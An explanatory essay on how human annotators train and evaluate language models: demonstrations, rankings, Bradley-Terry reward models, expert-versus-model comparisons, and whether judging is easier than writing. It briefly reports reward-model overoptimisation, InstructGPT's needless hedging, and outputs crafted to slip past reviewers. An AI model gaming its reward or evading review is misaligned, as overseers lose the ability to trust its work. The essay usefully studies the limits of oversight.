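# What human annotators should do once models write better answers than they can

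## What annotators do and how their work trains a model

AI companies pay annotators to produce or judge the material used to train and test language models. Their work comes late in a model's development. The developer first trains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The model acquires most of its knowledge in this stage, called pretraining, but it is not yet trained to answer questions. Fortune (2022) reported that a customer who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, might well get back more phrases of the same kind. That is a reasonable prediction, since a request on a web page is often one item in a list of requests. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used the same case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to explain why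 predicting text and doing what a user wants are different tasks.

Annotators supply evidence of what a good answer looks like. At first they did this largely by writing good answers themselves, which made sense while people wrote better answers than models did. On a growing range of questions people no longer do, so it matters which of the annotators' other jobs are still useful when a model's answer is better than any they could write.

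### The jobs

The most direct job is to write a demonstration, which is an answer for the model to imitate. For the moon question, it might begin: "In 1969 three people flew to the Moon in a rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder and walked around in big white suits."

Ranking takes less effort because the model writes several answers and the annotator only has to put them in order. Ranking just two answers is called a preference comparison. Annotators can also rate a single answer, say from 1 to 7, but according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. One reason is that it is much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). But as Lambert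 points out, the top answer need only be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Suppose a model's answer about Apollo 11 includes the sentence "Three astronauts walked on the Moon, and there is no gravity there, so they had to wear heavy boots." An annotator writing a critique would explain that only two astronauts walked on the Moon while Michael Collins stayed in orbit, and that the Moon does have gravity, about a sixth as strong as the Earth's. An annotator editing the answer would correct that sentence and leave the rest alone. Developers can combine the two jobs. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, pairs written feedback with edits that carry it out, so that models can learn both to criticise and to revise. *HelpSteer3* counted an edit as bad if the annotator ignored the feedback and changed whatever they personally thought needed changing.

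Annotators can also write a rubric before any answer exists. For the moon question, a rubric could give five points for explaining that people really walked on the Moon and three for using only words a six-year-old knows, and subtract four for a false statement about gravity. A person or a model can then use it to score as many answers as the developer likes. In verification, which is a narrower job, the annotator looks up one claim, such as "three astronauts walked on the Moon", and marks it true or false. When the answer is a number or code, a program can often do this instead.

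### The three stages of InstructGPT

InstructGPT is long out of date as a product, but it remains a good example of how these jobs help train a model. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They chose people partly by how often a candidate's rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

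In the first stage, the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations. As in pretraining, they adjusted the network to make each word of a demonstration more probable given the words before it.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) against 175 billion for the largest. They had replaced its last layer so that it produced a single score instead of a next word.

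No annotator took part in the third stage. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than anyone could afford to buy from people.

A reward model only approximates the judgement of the people who trained it, and the harder a model is optimised against it, the more its mistakes matter. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score as the model drifted from its first-stage version. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had used much the same method to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and had measured the effect of weakening the penalty. Annotators rated the summaries better after light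 optimisation, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new rankings of the newer model's answers, and can repeat the second and third stages many times. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. The training added little new knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put it at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training also passed on the annotators' standards, including unhelpful ones. When a user asked what happens when a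 cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused such hedging by telling annotators to reward epistemic humility.

### How rankings become scores

A reward model has to put out numbers, and annotators supply only orderings. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that Christiano and colleagues used to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

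P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, then 1 + exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal 1/0.75, or 4/3, so exp(−(rA − rB)) is 1/3 and the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other. The gaps add up, so if 75% also prefer B to another answer, C, then A scores about 2.2 above C, and the formula predicts that 90% would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

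Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and it doesn't show that the answer is right. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

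To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model learns from one verdict at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. If the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, the loss is 0.29 when the annotator picks A and 1.39 when the annotator picks B. Over many similar pairs in which people choose the A-like answer three times out of four, the total loss is lowest when the gap in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

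The 75% could arise in two ways. Every annotator may lean towards A but sometimes pick B by mistake, or three quarters of them may always want the moon story with the rocket in it and one quarter the one with the astronauts' lunch. The scores are the same in both cases. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the formula's assumption unreasonable for judgments pooled across raters, as they must be in any large dataset, though they use it for most of their analysis. The formula also underestimates careless mistakes, since it implies that they vanish once one answer is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time.

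### What limits imitation, and what limits ranking

A model that imitated its annotators perfectly would write as they do. Training on a demonstration makes the model more likely to produce every sentence in it, including errors such as a claim that the Moon has no gravity, and does not reward a better answer. As Stiennon and colleagues observe, this training also does not distinguish a serious mistake, such as inventing a fact, from a minor one, such as picking the wrong synonym.

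When annotators rank answers, they no longer have to be able to write them. An annotator might write a moon explanation worth 5 out of 10, while a model's attempts at the same question range from 4 to 8. If the annotator can spot the 8, training shifts the model towards answers like it, and the next batch may run from 6 to 9. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Demonstrating the move by controlling the robot's joints by hand would have been hard.

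For text, the early evidence comes from the Reddit summaries. Annotators preferred the summaries of a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that only imitated such summaries. A larger model trained on comparisons still won about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for the length of its summaries. However, the human summaries did not set a high standard. Reddit users had written them for their own posts, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equal quantity of careful demonstrations for a fair test. Training on comparisons therefore improved a model beyond the human summaries it had started from, but it is unknown how much the gap would have narrowed with better demonstrations. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a model as the judge. Reinforcement learning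 against a 20-billion-parameter judge gave better results on every benchmark than imitating the answers of a model six times that size.

A model trained by imitation can also do better than the people it imitates, because it imitates many of them at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. The model that imitated them got over 80% right. When people make errors independently, their wrong answers differ while their correct answers agree, so a model that always gives its most probable answer is in effect taking a vote. The model will still repeat a misconception that most of the people share.

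Shared misconceptions damage rankings as well. Rankings can improve a model only as far as annotators can tell better answers from worse ones. If annotators like the heavy-boots answer best, training will make the model give answers like it more often.

### Measuring how well annotators judge

To test an annotator, a researcher needs gold labels, which are verdicts there is good reason to trust, such as those from a known solution or a panel of experts. Accuracy is the share of an annotator's verdicts that match the gold labels. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the annotator accepts as right.

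Agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same verdict. It is easy to report because it needs no gold label. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of contractors agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50%. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators are poor judges. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows one pair of summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. The summaries in the first pair may simply have been about equally good.

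High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose that, of ten answers to the moon question, six are correct, three wrongly say that the Moon has no gravity, and one wrongly puts the landing in 1989. Three annotators, each working alone, reject the answer with the wrong year and accept the other nine. They agree 100% of the time, but their accuracy is 70% and their false positive rate is 75%. Hiring more people with the same mistaken belief about gravity would not change these figures.

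Accuracy also overstates how well annotators judge a good model. If only four answers in a hundred are wrong, annotators who accept every correct answer but still miss three of the four errors are 97% accurate. Somebody who accepts every answer without reading it is 96% accurate. Their false positive rates, the share of wrong answers they accept, are 75% and 100%, which give a much better idea of how well each of them judges.

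### Three ways for a model to be better

A model may write better prose than the annotator. For example, it might explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a comparison that the annotator would never have thought of but can immediately see is good. Most readers can likewise judge most novels, though they couldn't have written them. This is a strong reason to have annotators rank answers instead of writing them.

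The model's answer may include facts the annotator doesn't know. For example, alarms did go off in the lander's computer during the descent, but an annotator who has never heard of them can't tell from reading the answer whether that detail is true or made up. The annotator can find out, given a reliable source and enough paid time to consult it.

The model may also reason in a way that the annotator cannot follow. Suppose an engineer asks which path to the Moon would use the least fuel on a given launch date, and the model answers with twelve pages of orbital mechanics. The annotator could look up every constant and still not know whether the conclusion holds, because any mistake may lie in the step from one line to the next. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This keeps worthless judgments out of the data, but it also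 leaves the reward model with no judgments of the answers furthest beyond the annotators' abilities.

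## Blind comparisons of human and model answers

While training the language model Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's researchers set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets in favour of a few thousand better ones that they paid people to write. To check the quality of this work, they took 180 examples and compared the annotators' answers with those of a model trained on such demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and shifted their effort to preference comparisons, eventually collecting over 1.4 million.

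Meta's researchers gave up on safety demonstrations even sooner. After only a few thousand, the model was often answering dangerous requests in more detail than the average annotator did, and they relied on rankings from then on. They argued that a model may write things that even the best annotator would not think of, but people can still say which of two answers is better, much as people who cannot paint can still criticise a painting.

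The check was small and informal, and Meta gave no win rate for it. But the model didn't have to be better than its annotators for the result to matter, because a model that writes about as well as they do has little left to gain from imitating them. A harder test would compare the model with trained professionals who have plenty of time, using judges from the same profession who don't know who wrote which answer. OpenAI has since run tests close to this in medicine and office work.

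### Medicine

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians answered a representative set of health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their answers with those of several OpenAI models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for making decisions. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on these criteria. The panel also found that the model's answers missed warning signs, ignored what care was available locally or failed to ask for necessary information less often than the physicians' did.

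Those failures are better evidence than a general preference, because good writing cannot make up for a missed warning sign. However, OpenAI was testing its own product and did not say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

In April, OpenAI had published a different kind of test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, such as questions about a patient's care or requests to draft a document. Three or more physicians wrote and revised a rubric for each task. Specialists in the relevant field also answered every task, again with unlimited time and web access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the specialists scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the version of GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians,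 which can search the medical literature, scored 59.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as the specialists, at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored lower, at 36.1.

An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by all the positive points in the rubric (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). If a rubric offers 20 points and an answer earns 12 but loses 3 for an unsafe suggestion, it scores 9/20, or 45. The doctors' score of 43.7 therefore does not mean that they got most of the tasks wrong, since a brief, sound answer can score badly if the rubric lists many things it might have mentioned.

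Hicks and colleagues chose the 525 tasks partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's recent models. Difficult tasks are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the 15,079 candidates it came from. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the candidates are difficult, that a model scores 20 on those and 60 on the rest, and that a doctor scores 50 on both. The model averages 56 over all the candidates, more than the doctor, but 46 in the benchmark, where 35% of the tasks are difficult. About a third of the benchmark's tasks also came from physicians who were trying to make a model fail, and those tasks may not be as hard for a doctor.

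Hicks and colleagues picked tasks that were hard for OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.4 still came out ahead of the doctors. Its lead on ordinary cases is probably larger, unless the tasks that are hard for models are just as hard for doctors. We can infer much less from this selection about other companies' models. GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points on these tasks, so we can't conclude much about which model is better at medicine.

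Physicians wrote the criteria, but a model graded the answers against them. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, OpenAI's grader was GPT-5.4, the same model being compared with the doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the original HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from 2025. Its grader was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI found agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. But the choice of grader can move a score by more than the 4.4 points between GPT-5.4 and the doctors. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the company TietAI, scored one version of their own medical system at 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and 58.5 with GPT-5. Their system runs on Gemini models, so Gemini may have favoured answers similar to its own. It may also be a more lenient grader, in which case it would have raised the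 doctors' score too. Checking this would require regrading the doctors' answers.

Length is another possible explanation, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Hicks and colleagues introduced a correction for this. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, the correction is about 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, but 7.8 points on a set of difficult cases from the original HealthBench. On those cases, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,700. KMed-31B was ahead before the correction and 16 points behind after it.

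At 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors equals the effect of about 1,500 extra characters, or a couple of paragraphs. The clinician version's lead equals the effect of more than 5,000. So if the published scores are not already corrected for length, length might explain the smaller lead, but it is unlikely to explain the larger one. Models have also improved since. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a later model, lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for Astra and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lowest-scoring model in its tables.

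An average can hide specialties in which models are weak. An early version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 74.3 in nephrology and 24.3 in ophthalmology, and 94% of the points it missed on the positive criteria depended on specialist knowledge. A developer with results like these would have good reason to pay an ophthalmologist for demonstrations, whatever the overall score.

### Office work

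Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison for OpenAI in *GDPval*. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, most of which required producing a document, spreadsheet, presentation or other file. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a branded PDF manual for taking reservations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from the human and a model. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average.

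In September 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. In updated results at the ICLR conference in 2026, the top model reached about 74%. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval's public leaderboard, describes the scoring as blind comparison by experts, as in the original study. If OpenAI graded GPT-5.5 in the same way, experts still preferred the human work in about 15% of comparisons.

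The figure counts ties as well as wins, so parity between models and people is above 50%. If judges call a fifth of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, each side wins or ties 60%. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore some way short of parity, but 84.9% is well past it for any reasonable share of ties.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, slightly less often than the contractors who trained InstructGPT, so any one verdict is unreliable. But random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so they can't have produced the 85% win rate. A bias shared by most of the judges could have produced it.

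The judges could sometimes tell which work was the model's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style unchanged. They report that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised a model might mark its work up or down.

Polish can also affect which answer graders prefer. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate but ranked lower overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint files and 46% for PDFs but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5's was 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so formatting may not fully explain the gap. GPT-5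 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt that told it, among other things, to inspect its pages before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points.

The plain-text figures matter because most demonstrations are plain text. GDPval's 2025 results gave developers little reason to stop buying plain-text demonstrations from experienced professionals, even though the headline figure was close to 50%. The best headline figure has since risen by more than 37 points, but it doesn't show how much of that rise was in plain text.

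People also had an advantage on long tasks and vague ones. In the 2025 results, models did best on work that takes a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the job required. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on such well-defined, self-contained tasks would not mean that models could do a whole digital job. This is a strong objection to using GDPval to predict unemployment, but a weaker one to using it to decide about demonstrations, because an annotator writing a demonstration also gets a complete request and answers it once.

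A win rate counts a slightly worse answer the same as a dangerous one, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all ratings were in the catastrophic category, which included errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the experts disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. In most of the rest, they judged it usable but not as good as the human's. Paying for a professional's demonstration might therefore be worthwhile even when the model usually wins, because a few of its errors are serious.

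The newest GDPval scores are less useful for comparing models with professionals, because they are Elo ratings that rank models against other models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857.

### Code and literary prose

GDPval includes software developers, but most tests of code check whether the model's program works and don't involve a judge's preference. GPT-5.5 passed 73.1% of a set of OpenAI's internal programming tasks that would take a person an estimated 20 hours at the median. This is good evidence that it can do long pieces of work, but it doesn't show whether another programmer would rather maintain its code than a colleague's. An AI developer would want to know that before replacing human-written demonstrations of good style.

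OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 includes one informal comparison with an engineer. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had spent days trying to fix an app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. He later gave GPT-5.5 the broken version, and it produced the same kind of rewrite, which GPT-5.4 had failed to do. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose to help launch a product.

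These comparisons offer even less evidence about fiction and poetry. GDPval's occupations include editors and journalists but not novelists or poets, and a good manual for a golf club has little in common with a good short story. Meta's researchers took their analogy from art, but neither the medical tests nor GDPval shows that models write better literature than the people a developer could hire. The low win rates for plain text in 2025 are a reason not to assume that they do.

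### Whether experts' edits still improve an answer

A physician who writes worse answers than a model might still be able to improve the model's answers. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with the original HealthBench by giving physicians models' answers to work from. According to The Decoder's report on HealthBench, the physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024. On average, they could not improve the answers of models that came out months later.

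An average of zero could mean that doctors left all the answers much as they were, or that they improved some and made others worse by the same amount. In the second case, their edits would still be valuable if a developer could tell the good ones from the bad. The rubrics also limit what the experiment can detect, since a doctor gets no credit for correcting a mistake that no criterion covers.

For office work, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by reviewing a model's work and redoing the task from scratch if the work wasn't good enough. Doing the task took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been faster working alone. With GPT-5, which won 39%, the combined process was 1.12 times as fast as working alone. By the same formula, a model with an 80% win rate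 would cut the time roughly in half. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer correctly recognises which work is good enough, and it leaves out the harm from any catastrophic mistake the reviewer misses.

### Whether a profession can judge that it has been surpassed

The judges in OpenAI's medical comparison were doctors, and GDPval's judges came from the occupations they were judging. Experts can often recognize a better answer than they would have written themselves. A doctor who forgot to ask about a drug allergy will usually see that the question was needed when another answer includes it. Doctors will usually also notice a missed referral or an explanation that would confuse a patient. On points like these, a panel of doctors can establish that a model did better than their colleagues.

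A panel is less reliable when its members share the writers' mistakes. Suppose most doctors wrongly believe a treatment is safe for a certain patient. A model that advises against it will lose points for accuracy, and a doctor who recommends it will gain them, so the model will look worse than it is. The model will look better than it is if it makes a subtle error that no one on the panel knows enough to notice. You can't tell from the panel's votes which problem is more common. The rubrics that physicians agreed on in Hicks et al. have the same weakness.

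To find mistakes of this kind, researchers need evidence that does not depend on the panel's opinion, such as a later biopsy that shows which diagnosis was right. A developer deciding whether to buy more demonstrations from doctors can partly do without this evidence, because if other doctors see no advantage in the human answers, there is little reason to pay for them. The evidence matters much more if the developer then hires the same doctors to mark the model's answers for accuracy.

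## Theoretical arguments about when judging is easier than writing

A developer who stops paying doctors to write example answers, and pays them to mark a model's answers instead, is assuming that judging an answer takes less skill than writing one. Christiano and colleagues relied on this assumption in 2017 in trying to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" here means something like requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

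One reason judging can be easier than writing is that a judge can ignore how the result came about. A player must know which moves win to demonstrate a winning game of Go, but a spectator only has to see who won to judge it. The learning algorithm can then work out which moves led to the win.

Leike and colleagues also drew an analogy with computer science. Suppose a map shows 30 towns and some roads between them, and someone wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. There are more than 10³⁰ possible orders, and the time known methods take can grow exponentially with the number of towns. But anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off 30 towns and 30 roads. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make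 checking easier than solving for a large class of problems.

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, added everyday examples. Football fans can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. He also cited peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

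The 77% agreement between the two peer review committees overstates how much they agree about which papers are good. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement is better than chance, but it would mean that the second committee rejected 46% of the papers the first had accepted.

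The assumption that judging is easier than writing has exceptions, which its defenders list themselves. Leike pointed out that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is really yours. Similarly, an annotator who has to check an unexplained "yes" to the question "Is this bridge safe?" must do all the work of answering it. Leike and colleagues suggested also demanding an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

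### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth (2022) objected that the analogy with NP is nearly circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports the much narrower claim that judging is easier than solving when judging is easy.

Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gave an example in which judging is harder than writing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A commenter on his post offered a more familiar example. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403 is quick, but someone given only 10,403 and asked whether it is the product of two primes may try 25 smaller primes before reaching 101. With primes a thousand digits long, the multiplication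 is still easy, but the check is infeasible.

Other commenters replied that a solution should come with its proof. If the person who did the multiplication also hands over the factors, 101 and 103, the check is easy again. A judge can likewise send back any program if they can't tell that it will stop. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler.

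This is a good reply, but annotators who reject whatever they can't follow will reject some correct answers. Training on those verdicts would limit the model to answers that annotators can understand, which loses part of the benefit of a better model.

Wentworth worried mainly about adversaries. A reviewer can find some of a paper's faults in far less time than the paper took to write, but reviewers look good at this partly because nobody expects them to find every fault. If someone is searching for work that will fool the reviewer, the remaining faults will be the ones the reviewer misses. The commenter who described the sand answered that delegating work only requires a meaningful chance of catching a fault, and that faults are much easier to recognise once someone points them out. As evidence he mentioned a contest for C programs that look innocent but do something underhanded, where laypeople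 can usually see the trick fairly quickly when they are shown it. Leike makes the same point about software bugs in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and it is the main theoretical reason to give annotators a model that criticises answers.

However, confirming a reported bug is different from confirming that there are no bugs, because a single line of code can prove that a program is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. A judge who has confirmed and fixed ten reported bugs may still not know whether any remain.

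Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) with examples from his own house. He argued that if he picked a keyboard or a fridge at random and researched it, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in ways he had never thought to check. Buyers don't notice these flaws, he said, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Several commenters replied that the examples show that judging is hard but not that it is harder than making, since a person who can't find every flaw in a fridge would still build a far worse one.

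The commenters are right that judging is easier than writing, but it can still be too hard for an annotator. If a report takes an expert 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check properly, an annotator with one hour can't check it. A developer can replace demonstrations with judgments only if judging is easy enough for the people and time available, and comparing it with writing can't establish that.

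### Sudoku, proofs, literature reviews and plans

Sudoku is the clearest case for Leike's side. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses it as an example of a task that takes a long time to do and almost none to check. A judge only has to check nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and any mistake will appear in at least one of them. Wei's other example is the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. That holds for features like posting a photo, but a visitor can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

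A mathematical proof is easy to judge if it is written in a language a proof checker can read. The program checks every step, and the person only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. That can take some care. Wentworth notes that with software, stating precisely what you want may be as much work as writing the program. Without a proof checker, a person judging a forty-page proof has no short list of checks like the 27 for a sudoku. One false step anywhere can ruin the proof, and a convincing style can make that step harder to see.

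Each side is right about one part of judging a literature review. An annotator can look up any claim the review makes about a paper. If 4 of 40 citations are false, checking 10 at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one. But suppose the review is about a drug and leaves out the only two trials that found serious harm. Every sentence may be true, and the annotator would have to redo much of the literature search to discover the omission. This is a good reason to ask annotators for separate verdicts on whether the claims are correct and whether anything is missing, and to trust the first more.

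Wentworth is closest to right about long-term plans. An annotator can check the arithmetic in a thirty-year plan for a city's water supply, but can't foresee the droughts the city will face or see the better plan that the model didn't write. Even the outcome may not show whether the work was good. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all of 100 workers do their jobs properly. When it fails, the worker who built one connector still doesn't know whether the connector was at fault. Leike and colleagues also say that unaided people can't directly evaluate outcomes with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

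These cases suggest that having a way to expose mistakes other than the judge's impression matters more than the subject. In a talk on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and sees conceptual work as harder.

### Why most objections to a good model may be wrong

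Even when judging is fairly easy, a judge's objections become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. A judge catches 60% of the errors and wrongly objects to 10% of the right answers. (These rates are only for illustration; measured ones vary a great deal with the task.)

| | 950 right answers | 50 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge objects | 95 | 30 |
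| Judge accepts | 855 | 20 |

The judge objects 125 times and is correct in only 30 of those cases, or 24%. The judge is right about 885 of the 1,000 answers, or 88.5%, while someone who accepted every answer unread would be right about 95%.

If half the answers had been wrong, the same judge, taking the same care, would have caught 300 errors and made 50 false objections, so 86% of the objections would have been correct. At these rates, most objections are mistaken once the model is wrong less than one time in seven.

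The judge may still be worth paying, because accepting every answer catches no errors. If a developer throws away the 125 answers the judge objects to, the share of errors among the rest falls from 5% to 2.3%, but 95 good answers are lost. This is worthwhile if letting an error through is more than about 3.2 times as bad as losing a good answer. A wrong dose of a medicine surely meets that threshold, though a slightly dull birthday poem probably doesn't.

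The developer can do better by sending the 125 disputed answers to a specialist. If each takes ten minutes, the specialist spends about 21 hours and confirms 30 errors, or 42 minutes per error. Checking all 1,000 answers would take 167 hours and find 50 errors, or 200 minutes per error. These figures leave out the first judge's time and the specialist's own mistakes, but a first judge whose objections are usually wrong can still save the specialist a lot of work.

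The developer should not let the judge overrule the model. If the answers are verdicts of true or false, reversing the 125 disputed ones would correct 30 and spoil 95, leaving 885 right instead of 950. An annotator who edits answers without looking anything up is in much the same position. When either one objects to a good model's answer, the developer should check it, but the objection alone is usually not enough reason to change it.

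Training depends on whether right answers get better scores than wrong ones. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones will therefore push the model toward right answers, even if the model rarely makes errors, while a judge who accepts everything will not. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are spread fairly evenly, and in practice they may not be.

### When voting helps and when it makes things worse

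An obvious way to improve on one fallible judge is to hire several and take a vote. Suppose each of five judges is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four judges are right. The majority of five judges is therefore right 76% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), under which a larger group's majority is more likely to be right if the judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

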